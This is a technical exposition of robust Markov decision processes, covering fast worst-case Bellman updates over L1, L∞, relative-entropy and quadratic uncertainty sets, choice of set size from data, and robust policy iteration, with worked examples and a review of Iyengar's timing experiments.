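$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s').$$

With $n$ states, an ordinary MDP needs one such sum, which takes on the order of $n$ operations. If the uncertainty set is a finite list of $K$ distributions, the planner computes $K$ sums and keeps the smallest. If it is a polytope, the inner problem is a linear program. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* that the running time of general solvers can grow as $n^3$, making them too slow at a few hundred states.

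The faster methods rely on the shape of the set. In most applications, the set contains all distributions within some distance of a nominal distribution $q$, usually estimated from data. The running example has three next states with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 10, 4 and 0, so the nominal mean is 6.2.

### L1 balls

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving an amount $c$ of probability from one state to another uses up $2c$ of this distance, so nature can move at most $\kappa/2$ in total within a ball of radius $\kappa$. Each unit moved lowers the mean by the difference between the two states' values. Nature therefore takes probability from states in descending order of value and gives it all to the lowest-value state.

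With a radius of 0.4, nature moves a probability of 0.2 from the first state to the third, which gives the worst distribution $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$ and lowers the mean to 4.2. Sorting the states takes $O(n\log n)$ steps, and the transfers need only one pass through the sorted list.

Iyengar reaches the same minimum through a dual problem, which replaces the search over distributions by a search for one cut-off $\alpha$ on the values:

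$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\min(v,\alpha)]-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,(\alpha-v_{\min})\Big\}.$$

The best cut-off is the smallest value such that the states above it have a total nominal probability below $\kappa/2$. Iyengar's report mistakenly compares this probability with $\kappa$. At a radius of 0.6 in the example, the printed rule selects a cut-off of 4 instead of 10. The dual expression then gives 2.0, although the true minimum is 3.2.

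### Interval and L∞ sets

An interval set gives each probability its own lower and upper limit. The L∞ ball of radius $\rho$ is the special case in which every probability must stay within $\rho$ of its nominal value. The lowest-value state can no longer receive all the probability moved from other states, because its own probability has an upper limit too.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs*, describe a two-pointer method for L∞ balls. They credit it to Behzadian, Petrik and Ho (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for $L_\infty$-constrained S-rectangular Robust MDPs*. Their version maximises a cost. For a nature that minimises reward, it runs as follows:

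1. Sort the states by value. Start at the nominal distribution, with the highest-value state as donor and the lowest-value state as receiver.
2. Move probability from donor to receiver until the donor reaches its lower limit or the receiver its upper limit.
3. Replace the state that reached its limit by its neighbour in the sorted list, and repeat until donor and receiver are the same state.

There are at most $n-1$ transfers, so sorting again dominates the running time, which is of order $n\log n$. When the method stops, every state above the meeting point is at its lower limit and every state below it is at its upper limit. No probability can then move to a lower-value state, so the distribution is optimal. At most one state ends strictly between its limits, so nature chooses from a finite number of distributions.

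With an L∞ radius of 0.1, moving 0.1 from the first state to the third takes both to their limits and gives $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, with a mean of 5.2. Unequal limits can require more transfers. For example, the first probability might have to lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the second between 0.1 and 0.35, and the third between 0.1 and 0.3. Moving 0.1 from the first state to the third takes the third to its upper limit, and moving another 0.05 from the first to the second does the same for the second. This gives $(0.35, 0.35, 0.3)$, with a mean of 4.9.

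A small L∞ radius can allow large changes when there are many next states. If 100 states each have a nominal probability of 0.01, the worst case within a radius of 0.01 removes all probability from the 50 best states and doubles it for the other 50. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that interval sets can describe statistical error poorly and lead to very cautious policies. Iyengar advises against L∞ balls because they have no basis in statistical theory, which leaves the planner no principled way to choose the radius. By contrast, Asadi and colleagues argue that a limit on the error in each probability is easy to interpret and arises naturally from sampling. Separate confidence intervals for the probabilities, corrected for the number of intervals, do give a valid set, so Iyengar's objection goes too far, but such a set can still be much larger than the data require.

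### Relative-entropy balls

The relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, of $p$ from $q$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}.$$

The relative entropy $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A relative-entropy ball contains every $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,q)\le t$. Because its boundary is curved, moving probability between pairs of states no longer solves the inner problem, but we can solve it by searching over a single number.

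For any $\theta>0$, define a tilted distribution that shifts probability towards low-value states:

$$p_\theta(s')=\frac{q(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\theta}}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{s'}q(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\theta}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $p$ with finite $D(p\,\|\,q)$,

$$D(p\,\|\,p_\theta)=D(p\,\|\,q)+\frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_p[v]+\ln Z_\theta.$$

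The left side is never negative, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is at most $t$ inside the ball. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[v]\;\ge\;-\theta t-\theta\ln Z_\theta.$$

The two sides are equal if $p=p_\theta$ and $p_\theta$ lies on the boundary of the ball, so the minimum over the ball equals the maximum of the right side over the single variable $\theta$. Such a $\theta$ exists unless $t\ge-\ln q_{\min}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the nominal probability of the lowest-value states. In that case the ball contains a distribution that puts all its probability on those states, and the minimum is the lowest value.

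Otherwise the planner finds $\theta$ by bisection. The right side of the bound has slope $D(p_\theta\,\|\,q)-t$, and $D(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$ falls as $\theta$ rises. If the tilted distribution at the midpoint of the current interval lies outside the ball, $\theta$ is too small, and if it lies inside, $\theta$ is too large. Iyengar shows that the search can start from the interval between 0 and $\Delta/t$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values. An error of at most $\delta$ requires

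$$\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\Delta\,\max\{t,\,|t+\ln q_{\min}|\}}{2\,t\,\delta}\right\rceil$$

halvings, each with one pass through the states.

With $t=0.08$ in the example, 17 halvings guarantee an error of at most 0.001. The search finds $\theta\approx10.3$, a worst distribution of about $(0.319, 0.343, 0.338)$ and a mean of 4.56. Because the bound holds for every $\theta$, any error from stopping early makes the answer too low. Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithms require this property because they allow only pessimistic errors.

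Nilim and El Ghaoui also use sets with the two distributions exchanged, $D(q\,\|\,p)\le t$. These likelihood sets contain the distributions under which the observed data are not too improbable. If every nominal probability is positive, the worst distribution is proportional to $q(s')/(v(s')-\mu)$ for some number $\mu$ below the lowest value, so bisection on $\mu$ works here too. With $t=0.08$, the mean under this distribution is 4.54. For both kinds of set, they give a running time of order $n\log(v_{\max}/\delta)$, where $v_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the values.

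The order of the arguments matters most for transitions missing from the data. If $q(s')=0$, then $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite for any $p$ that gives $s'$ a positive probability, so nature can never use that transition, whereas a likelihood set allows it. In another variant, Nilim and El Ghaoui combine the observed frequencies with a prior distribution.

### The quadratic approximation

Iyengar also replaces the relative entropy by a quadratic expression:

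$$\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-q(s'))^2}{q(s')}\le t.$$

As long as no probability reaches zero, the minimum has a closed form, $\mathbb{E}_q[v]-\sqrt{t\,\mathrm{Var}_q[v]}$. In the example the variance is 16.36, so $t=0.08$ gives 5.06. Once $t$ exceeds about 1.13, the formula would make the first state's probability negative. Iyengar handles such cases with a cut-off, as for L1 balls:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\min(v,\alpha)]-\sqrt{t\,\mathrm{Var}_q[\min(v,\alpha)]}\Big\}.$$

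After sorting the values, the planner keeps running sums that give the mean and variance for any cut-off. Between two neighbouring values, the best cut-off solves a quadratic equation. Checking all the gaps takes one pass, so the total time is again of order $n\log n$. Iyengar states that Nilim and El Ghaoui could solve this problem only by dropping the requirement $p\ge0$.

The quadratic set gives the planner less protection than the relative entropy ball with the same $t$, so Iyengar's description of it as a conservative approximation is misleading. Since $\ln x\le x-1$, the quadratic expression is never smaller than the relative entropy, and the quadratic set lies inside the entropy ball. Nature therefore has fewer options, and the worst-case mean is 5.06 instead of 4.56. For small deviations the quadratic expression is about twice the relative entropy, so doubling $t$ for the quadratic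 set removes most of the difference and gives 4.58.

| Set | Size | Worst distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.2 |
| L∞ ball | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 5.2 |
| Quadratic set | 0.08 | (0.367, 0.346, 0.287) | 5.06 |
| Relative-entropy ball | 0.08 | (0.319, 0.343, 0.338) | 4.56 |
| Likelihood set | 0.08 | (0.328, 0.317, 0.356) | 4.54 |
| L1 ball | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4.2 |

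Iyengar timed value iteration with quadratic sets. On the problems with 500 states, the robust version took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one. In a second experiment, the ratio of robust to ordinary running time rose from 1.4 at 400 states to 4.8 at 2,000. The $\log n$ factor from sorting grows by only about 27% over that range, so sorting alone does not explain the increase. Iyengar notes that the measured times stay below the level expected from a logarithmic factor but seem to approach it, and that the code still needed optimising.

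### Choosing the size from data

Suppose the planner has recorded $M$ transitions from a state-action pair and uses the observed frequencies as $q$. If $p$ is the true distribution, then $2M\,D(p\,\|\,q)$ approaches a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom as $M$ grows. For a confidence level $\omega$, Iyengar therefore sets

$$t=\frac{F_{n-1}^{-1}(\omega)}{2M},$$

where $F_{n-1}^{-1}(\omega)$ is the value that such a chi-squared variable stays below with probability $\omega$. For three next states and 95% confidence it is 5.99, so $t=0.08$ corresponds to about 37 observations. Four times as many observations would reduce $t$ to a quarter.

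Pinsker's inequality, $D(p\,\|\,q)\ge\tfrac12\|p-q\|_1^2$, turns this into an L1 radius of $\sqrt{2t}$. A ball of that radius contains the whole entropy ball, and $t=0.08$ gives the radius of 0.4 used above. Iyengar's report gives the radius as $\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,t}$, which is correct only for logarithms to base 2, whereas the chi-squared result requires natural logarithms. In the example, this formula gives 0.333, but the worst distribution in the entropy ball is at an L1 distance of 0.362 from $q$, so it lies outside the smaller ball. Ho and colleagues mention that L1 radii can also come from Hoeffding-style bounds on the sampling error.

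The confidence level applies to one state-action pair at a time. With 100 pairs at 95% each and independent errors, the chance that every set contains the true distribution is only about 0.6%. A guarantee for the whole model therefore needs a higher confidence level for each pair. The chi-squared result is also a large-sample approximation. It fails if a possible transition is missing from the data, because the observed frequency is then zero and the entropy ball excludes the true distribution however large $t$ is.

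### From inner errors to value errors

For rational data, the methods for finite lists, L1 balls, interval sets and L∞ balls give exact minima, since they use only arithmetic and comparisons. The quadratic method also ends after finitely many steps, but it takes a square root. Its answer in the example is $6.2-\sqrt{818}/25$, an irrational number that a computer has to round. For relative-entropy and likelihood sets, bisection finds the minimum only to within a tolerance.

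Suppose that in every sweep each computed action value is within $\delta$ of the correct one. Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the error, so the new estimate $V_{k+1}$ is within $\delta$ of $\mathcal{L}V_k$. By the contraction property,

$$\|V_{k+1}-V^*\|\le\|V_{k+1}-\mathcal{L}V_k\|+\|\mathcal{L}V_k-\mathcal{L}V^*\|\le\delta+\gamma\,\|V_k-V^*\|.$$

Applying this inequality $k$ times gives

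$$\|V_k-V^*\|\le\gamma^k\|V_0-V^*\|+\delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1})\le\gamma^k\|V_0-V^*\|+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term vanishes as the sweeps continue, and the second remains because the solver is inexact. No smaller bound holds in general, because a solver whose answers are always $\delta$ too low makes the estimates converge to $V^*-\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\delta$ is the error in the complete action value. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm, $\delta$ is the error in the expected next value, which is why the bound given earlier has an extra factor of $\gamma$.

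An inner error of 0.001 can thus grow to 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9$ and to 0.1 at $\gamma=0.99$. A smaller bisection tolerance can offset this growth, and making it ten times smaller takes only three or four more halvings.

### Faster updates and linked actions

Ho and colleagues' 2018 method for L1 balls finds the worst distribution for every radius at once. It starts at radius zero, where the worst distribution is $q$, and tracks how that distribution changes as the radius grows. At each stage, probability moves from one state to one other state, so the worst-case mean is piecewise linear in the radius. In the example, the mean falls by 5 per unit of radius until the first state has no probability left, at radius 1. It then falls by 2 per unit until the third state has all the probability, at radius 1.6.

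The method also covers weighted L1 norms, in which changes to some probabilities use up more of the radius than changes to others. The state that receives probability can then change with the radius, and a state may receive probability at one radius and donate it at another. For the unweighted norm, the method takes time of order $n\log n$ per action. For arbitrary weights, the time can be quadratic in $n$, although discarding states that can never be the best receiver usually reduces it.

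Knowing the whole chain matters for s-rectangular sets, where the actions in a state share one budget for deviations. Suppose a second action leads to the same three states with nominal probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for a nominal mean of 5.0. If each action has its own L1 radius of 0.4, the worst-case means are 4.2 for the first action and 3.0 for the second, so the state is worth 4.2. Now suppose the two deviations together may not exceed 0.4. Always taking the first action still guarantees only 4.2, because the whole budget can be used on that action. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin guarantees 4.6, however the budget is divided.

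Ho and colleagues compute this value from the budget nature needs to push the value of every action down to a level $u$. In the example, reaching 4.6 takes 0.32 for the first action and 0.08 for the second, which together use the whole budget. The value of the state is the lowest level nature can reach within the budget, which can be found by bisection. Because the chains have finitely many corners, the search can jump between corners and find the exact answer. With $m$ actions, the computation for one state takes time of order $nm\log(nm)$ for the plain norm, compared with $nm$ in an ordinary MDP.

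In their timings of single updates with separate sets for each action, the method was about 1,000 times faster than the commercial solver Gurobi for plain L1 balls and about 100 times faster for weighted ones. With linked actions it was typically 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, reaching 49,000 times on random problems with 200 states and 200 actions. These figures show how slow a general solver is on such small, structured problems, but not whether the method is faster than Iyengar's sorting method, which they left out of the comparison as a special case of their own.

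For L∞ sets with linked actions, Behzadian and colleagues also follow the worst distribution as the radius grows and bisect on the value. Their exact update takes almost linear time in the numbers of states and actions, whereas general linear programming takes cubic time. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than a commercial solver.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives a more general method. The method covers any set that limits the sum of the actions' deviations, if the deviation measure is convex and meets mild conditions. An outer bisection again looks for the lowest level $u$ for which this sum stays within the limit. For each action, an inner routine finds the smallest deviation from $q$ that brings the mean down to $u$, so a new kind of set requires only a new inner routine.

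An ordinary sweep over all states takes on the order of $mn^2$ operations. Ignoring logarithmic terms in the accuracy, a robust sweep takes on the order of $mn^2\log n$ operations for sets defined by weighted L1 norms, compared with the best earlier bound of $mn^3\log n$. It takes on the order of $mn^2\log m$ for relative-entropy and likelihood sets, and $mn^3$ for sets defined by weighted quadratic norms.

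In timings of single updates on synthetic problems with up to 100 states, the new method was 10 to 430 times faster than three commercial solvers for L1 sets and 4 to 260 times faster for quadratic sets. It was 30 to 300 times faster than MOSEK, the only one of the three that handles logarithms directly, for relative-entropy sets and 70 to 600 times faster for likelihood sets. The solvers ran on a reformulation that suited them, which makes this a fairer test than timing them on the original max-min problem. On the largest L1 problems, the new method was also up to 30 times faster than the 2018 algorithm.

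## Robust policy iteration

In the machine example, value iteration picked the right action in G from the third sweep on, but its estimates took 83 sweeps to come within 0.01 of the true values. Most of those sweeps only refined the value of a policy that no longer changed. Policy iteration avoids this work by searching over policies. It computes the full robust value of one policy, uses that value to look for better actions, and repeats the process with the improved policy. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the search can end with an exactly optimal one, whereas value iteration usually only approaches the optimum.

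### The algorithm

Iyengar's version takes a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For $k=0,1,2,\dots$ it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the robust value $V^{\pi_k}$ of the current policy in every state.
2. For every state and action, solve the inner problem with $V^{\pi_k}$ as the value of the next state: $$Q_k(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi_k}(s')\big].$$
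3. In each state, keep the old action if its $Q_k$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Otherwise switch to an action that is.
4. Stop if no state has switched. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the new policy.

We take $\varepsilon=0$ for now, so steps 2 and 3 amount to one sweep of value iteration starting from $V^{\pi_k}$. Only the evaluation in step 1 is new. In an ordinary MDP, evaluating a fixed policy means solving $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. In a robust MDP, fixing the policy gives a robust Markov chain, in which nature still chooses the transition probabilities, and the value solves $V^\pi=\mathcal{L}_\pi V^\pi$. Here $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is again the robust Bellman operator with the policy's action in place of the maximum. The minimum over nature's choices makes these equations nonlinear, so evaluating a policy is itself an optimisation problem.

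The rule about keeping old actions matters when actions tie. If two actions in a state are both optimal, a program that breaks ties at random could keep switching between them for a long time, changing the policy without changing its value.

### Evaluation as a convex program

Iyengar's Lemma 2 turns evaluation into a maximisation. For any positive weights $\alpha(s)$, the robust value $V^\pi$ is the only solution of

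$$\max_V\;\sum_s\alpha(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\le\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\;\;\text{for all } s \text{ and all } p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s)).$$

There is one constraint for every distribution in every set, so usually infinitely many. Together they require that $V\le\mathcal{L}_\pi V$. $V^\pi$ meets this condition with equality. For any other $V$ that meets it, applying $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ again and again gives

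$$V\le\mathcal{L}_\pi V\le\mathcal{L}_\pi^2V\le\dots,$$

and the sequence converges to $V^\pi$. So $V^\pi$ is at least as large as every permitted $V$ in all states at once, which is why the choice of weights makes no difference. (A state with weight zero would not count in the sum, and the solution could then put its value too low.)

For the policy "run" in the machine example, four constraints are enough. An expectation is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum over an interval lies at an endpoint, and the program reduces to

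$$V(G)\le10+0.9\,\big(pV(G)+(1-p)V(B)\big),\quad p\in\{0.7,\,0.9\},$$
$$V(B)\le0.9\,\big(qV(G)+(1-q)V(B)\big),\quad q\in\{0.4,\,0.6\}.$$

At the maximum, the constraints for $p=0.7$ and $q=0.4$ hold with equality. They give $V(G)=4600/73\approx63.01$ and $V(B)=3600/73\approx49.32$.

The program is convex because each constraint is linear in $V$ and so defines a half-space, and any intersection of half-spaces is convex. (Iyengar cites linearity in $p$, but that explains why an interval can be reduced to its endpoints, not why the program is convex.) A solver still needs a finite description of the constraints, and Iyengar expects efficient evaluation only if a small collection of ordinary constraints can replace them. Duality provides such a collection for some uncertainty sets. For polytopes, Pérez evaluates each policy with a linear program.

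It would be simpler to solve the whole problem with one program and skip the search over policies. In an ordinary MDP this works: the optimal value is the smallest $V$ that satisfies $V(s)\ge\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma V]$ for every action. The robust version of the constraint is

$$V(s)\ge\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\quad\text{for all } a.$$

An estimate satisfies the constraint for a given action if the inequality holds for at least one $p$. The estimates that satisfy it therefore form a union of half-spaces, which is generally not convex. Iyengar concludes that the linear programming method does not appear to have a tractable robust counterpart. (The technical report prints this program as a maximisation, but it should be a minimisation, because adding a positive constant to every value never violates the constraints.) Policy iteration avoids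 this difficulty by fixing the planner's actions during each evaluation, which leaves a convex problem each time.

### The machine example

Suppose the operator starts with the policy "run".

| Round | Action in G | $V(G)$ | $V(B)$ | $Q$ of "run" | $Q$ of "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | 63.01 | 49.32 | 63.01 | 63.48 |
| 2 | careful | 66.91 | 52.36 | 66.29 | 66.91 |

In the first round, "careful" has the value $8+0.9\,(0.9\cdot63.01+0.1\cdot49.32)\approx63.48$, which exceeds 63.01, so the algorithm switches to it. The second evaluation gives $V(G)=736/11$ and $V(B)=576/11$. "Careful" is now better by 0.62, no action changes, and the algorithm stops with the exact optimal robust value.

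The comparison in the first round shows a gain of only 0.47, but the new policy is worth 3.90 more than the old one. The first figure is smaller because $Q$ is computed for an operator who is careful once and runs the machine hard from then on, while the next evaluation includes the benefit of being careful every time.

### Why the values never fall

Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi'$ the next one. In a state that keeps its action, the chosen action has the value $V^\pi(s)$, by the equation for $V^\pi$. In a state that switches, the new action has a strictly higher value than the old one. Hence $\mathcal{L}_{\pi'}V^\pi\ge V^\pi$, with strict inequality wherever the policy has changed. Applying $\mathcal{L}_{\pi'}$ repeatedly preserves the order and converges to $V^{\pi'}$, so

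$$V^{\pi'}\ge\mathcal{L}_{\pi'}V^\pi\ge V^\pi.$$

The robust value does not decrease in any state, and it strictly increases in every state where the policy's action changed. The worst-case distributions may differ under the new policy, but the argument still holds because $\mathcal{L}_{\pi'}$ recomputes the minimum each time it is applied.

The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ deterministic policies, so the loop must end. When it does, the current action is best in every state, which means $\mathcal{L}V^\pi=V^\pi$. Only the optimal robust value solves that equation, so $\pi$ is optimal. Iyengar cites a theorem on ordinary MDPs in Puterman's 1994 textbook for this proof. The argument carries over to the robust case because, as Iyengar had proved, $\mathcal{L}_{\pi'}$ is an order-preserving contraction whose fixed point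 is the robust value of $\pi'$.

The same argument works if the planner changes the policy in only one state per round. Grand-Clément shows that any suboptimal policy can be changed in a single state so that its value rises in at least one state and falls in none. A planner who looks only at the return from one starting state may find no change that improves it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the process earns a reward only if the planner takes the right action in both the first and second states. If both actions are wrong, correcting either one alone leaves the return from the start at zero. Policy iteration still reaches the optimal policy because it tracks the value of every state. It corrects the action in the second state first, after which correcting the action in the first state raises the return from the start.

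The inequality also gives a rate. With exact greedy choices, $\mathcal{L}_{\pi'}V^\pi=\mathcal{L}V^\pi$, and therefore

$$0\le V^*-V^{\pi'}\le\mathcal{L}V^*-\mathcal{L}V^\pi\le\gamma\,\|V^*-V^\pi\|.$$

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so a round of policy iteration is at least as good as a sweep of value iteration from the same values. This rate alone does not determine when the last suboptimal action will disappear. The number of policies bounds the number of rounds, but this bound is useless in practice because it is $10^{500}$ for 500 states and 10 actions. Later work gave much better bounds on the number of rounds for a fixed discount factor.

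### The tolerance in the improvement step

The values still never decrease when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is positive. A state switches actions only if its old action is worse than the best one by more than $\varepsilon$. The new action is worse than the best by at most $\varepsilon$, so it is strictly better than the old one. The loop therefore ends as before.

Iyengar describes the final policy as $\varepsilon$-optimal, but the stopping test does not guarantee this. When no state switches, each current action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so $\mathcal{L}V^\pi\le V^\pi+\varepsilon$. The one-sided bound from the analysis of value iteration then gives

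$$V^*\le V^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The one-state example from value iteration attains this bound when its two actions have rewards 0 and $-\varepsilon$. Suppose the algorithm starts with the second action, whose value is $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Taking the first action once and then returning to the second has value $-\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $\varepsilon$ higher. This improvement is within the tolerance, so the algorithm keeps the second action and stops immediately. The optimal value is 0, and the returned policy falls short of it by $10\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and by $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

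Multiplying the tolerance by $1-\gamma$ restores the stated accuracy, as it does for the slack in Iyengar's value iteration. With finitely many actions and exact arithmetic, the planner can set the tolerance to zero.

A tolerance helps when the evaluation is inexact. Suppose each computed state value may be wrong by up to $\eta$. Each action value may then be wrong by up to $\gamma\eta$, so an action that looks better by less than $2\gamma\eta$ may be worse, and the algorithm could switch back and forth between two nearly equal actions. The planner can prevent this by switching to the action with the highest computed value only if it beats the current action by more than $2\gamma\eta$. Every switch is then a true improvement, and the termination proof applies again. When the algorithm stops, the true value of each current action is within $4\gamma\eta$ of the best, so the policy's value is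 within $4\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal.

### Satia and Lave's evaluation loop

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, gave variants of policy iteration for a nature that minimises the reward and for one that maximises it. They also used the two resulting policies to get lower and upper bounds on the return in a Bayesian version of the problem. According to Iyengar, they evaluated a fixed policy $\pi$ with a loop of their own:

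1. Pick any distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))$ for each state, and solve the linear equations for the value of $\pi$ under these distributions.
2. Holding that value fixed, let nature choose the worst distribution in each state. If the value also satisfies the equations under the new distributions, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the new distributions.

This loop converges, though Iyengar objected that its convergence was unclear and that Satia and Lave had not shown it. It converges because it is policy iteration carried out by nature. Once the planner's policy is fixed, only nature makes decisions. Its actions in state $s$ are the distributions in $\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))$, and it chooses them to minimize the reward. Nature therefore faces an ordinary MDP, except that it may have infinitely many actions. Grand-Clément calls this the adversarial MDP. Asadi and colleagues analyse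 the same loop for robust Markov chains, with costs in place of rewards.

The proof mirrors the one for the planner. Let $V_k$ be the value of $\pi$ under nature's $k$-th choice of distributions. That choice is only one of nature's options, so minimising over all of them gives $\mathcal{L}_\pi V_k\le V_k$. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the same update with the distributions fixed at nature's next choice. This choice attains the minimum at $V_k$, so $\mathcal{M}V_k=\mathcal{L}_\pi V_k\le V_k$. Further applications of $\mathcal{M}$ can only lower the result, and they converge to $V_{k+1}$. No fixed choice can push the value below the worst case, so

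$$V^\pi\le V_{k+1}\le\mathcal{L}_\pi V_k\le V_k.$$

Subtracting $V^\pi=\mathcal{L}_\pi V^\pi$ and using the contraction property gives

$$0\le V_{k+1}-V^\pi\le\mathcal{L}_\pi V_k-\mathcal{L}_\pi V^\pi\le\gamma\,\|V_k-V^\pi\|.$$

The error after $k$ rounds is therefore at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. Grand-Clément states this rate for closed s-rectangular uncertainty sets, which include the closed (s,a)-rectangular ones and need not be convex.

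For the policy "run" in the machine example, suppose nature starts at the midpoints 0.8 and 0.5. The first linear system gives values of about 75.3 and 61.6. Nature then moves to the lowest probabilities, 0.7 and 0.4, and the second system gives 63.0 and 49.3. Nature cannot lower these values further, so the loop ends with the exact robust value.

Such exact termination is typical when the uncertainty sets are polytopes. Nature can always choose a corner of each polytope, and there are finitely many combinations of corners. No combination recurs, because the value falls in every round until the loop stops, so the loop must stop after finitely many rounds. It is harder to determine how many rounds this can take, and solving robust MDPs exactly depends partly on the answer.

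With curved sets the loop may never finish. Take a state A that earns nothing and leads back to A, to a state worth 10, or to a state worth 0, with nominal probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Nature chooses from the quadratic set of size $t=0.25$ around these probabilities, and $\gamma=0.9$. If nature starts from the nominal distribution, the loop gives A these values:

| Round | Value of A | Error |
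|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2188 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 1.3863 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.1975 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 1.1968 | about $10^{-8}$ |

No round reaches the exact value, because the worst distribution shifts slightly whenever the value of A changes. The errors still shrink much faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.9. Fixing nature's distribution replaces the curved function $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ with its tangent at the current estimate, so the loop is Newton's method for solving $V=\mathcal{L}_\pi V$. A plain evaluation sweep removes only slightly more than half of the error in this example.

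Every $V_k$ is at least as large as $V^\pi$, so a planner who stops the loop early overestimates the policy's worst-case reward, whereas the errors in Nilim and El Ghaoui's inexact methods are conservative. The one-sided bounds also correct for this. If nature's next choice would lower the estimate by at most $c$ in every state, then $V_k-c/(1-\gamma)$ is a lower bound on the robust value.

Robust policy iteration can fail to converge if the planner and nature update their choices together. This scheme is meant to save time. Each iteration evaluates the policy under nature's current distributions by solving a single linear system, and then both sides change their choices. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, trace the idea to a 1969 algorithm by Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak for Markov games, in which two opponents act in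 each state, and warn that it can loop forever over suboptimal policies. The planner's changes push the value up and nature's push it down, so the proof that no policy recurs fails. Iyengar's algorithm, which Badger and colleagues identify with the Hoffman-Karp algorithm for Markov games, avoids the problem by computing nature's full response to the current policy before changing that policy.

### Few rounds, but expensive ones

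Iyengar also ran policy iteration on the random problems used to test value iteration, with quadratic uncertainty sets and ten problems per setting. The first experiment used 500 states and varied the confidence level of the sets from 5% to 95%.

| Algorithm | Sweeps or rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 153.2 to 154.2 | 4.6 to 4.8 |
| Robust value iteration | 150.7 to 152.9 | 8.2 to 8.9 |
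| Ordinary policy iteration | 3.3 to 3.9 | 4.2 to 4.4 |
| Robust policy iteration | 2.8 to 3.0 | 6.5 to 7.1 |

Robust policy iteration took about a fiftieth as many rounds as value iteration took sweeps, but it saved only a fifth to a quarter of the time, because each round included a value iteration of its own, with one action per state instead of ten. In these tests, Iyengar evaluated each policy by applying $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ repeatedly until the value settled, rather than by solving the convex program of Lemma 2.

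By a rough count, policy iteration should have saved more time. If each evaluation took about 150 sweeps, three rounds would require solving 225,000 inner problems for evaluation and 15,000 for improvement. Value iteration solves more than 750,000, so policy iteration should take about a third as long. It took about four fifths as long in this experiment and slightly under half as long in the second, which fixed the confidence level at 95% and varied the number of states. Iyengar does not explain the difference.

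| States | Value iteration, ordinary (s) | Value iteration, robust (s) | Policy iteration, ordinary (s) | Policy iteration, robust (s) | Robust policy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 3.84 | 5.35 | 1.72 | 2.42 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 84.0 | 11.5 | 36.4 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 136.4 | 649.5 | 55.3 | 322.5 | 3.8 |

The number of rounds hardly changes with the size of the problem, staying between 3.2 and 3.8 at all ten sizes that Iyengar tested, but the tests used random problems, which may be unusually easy. If an action's random transitions spread over many states, the values of the next states average out, so all actions have nearly the same expected future value and the immediate reward largely determines which action is best. Iyengar does not report how widely the transitions spread in these tests.

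The times are harder to interpret because features of the MATLAB code must have affected them. At 200 states the robust algorithms finished sooner than the ordinary ones, although they do more work per sweep. Between 400 and 2,000 states, the time for robust policy iteration grew by a factor of 133, slightly more than the cube of the fivefold increase in size. Solving the inner problem by sorting should give a factor of only about 32, which is close to the growth Iyengar measured for ordinary policy iteration.

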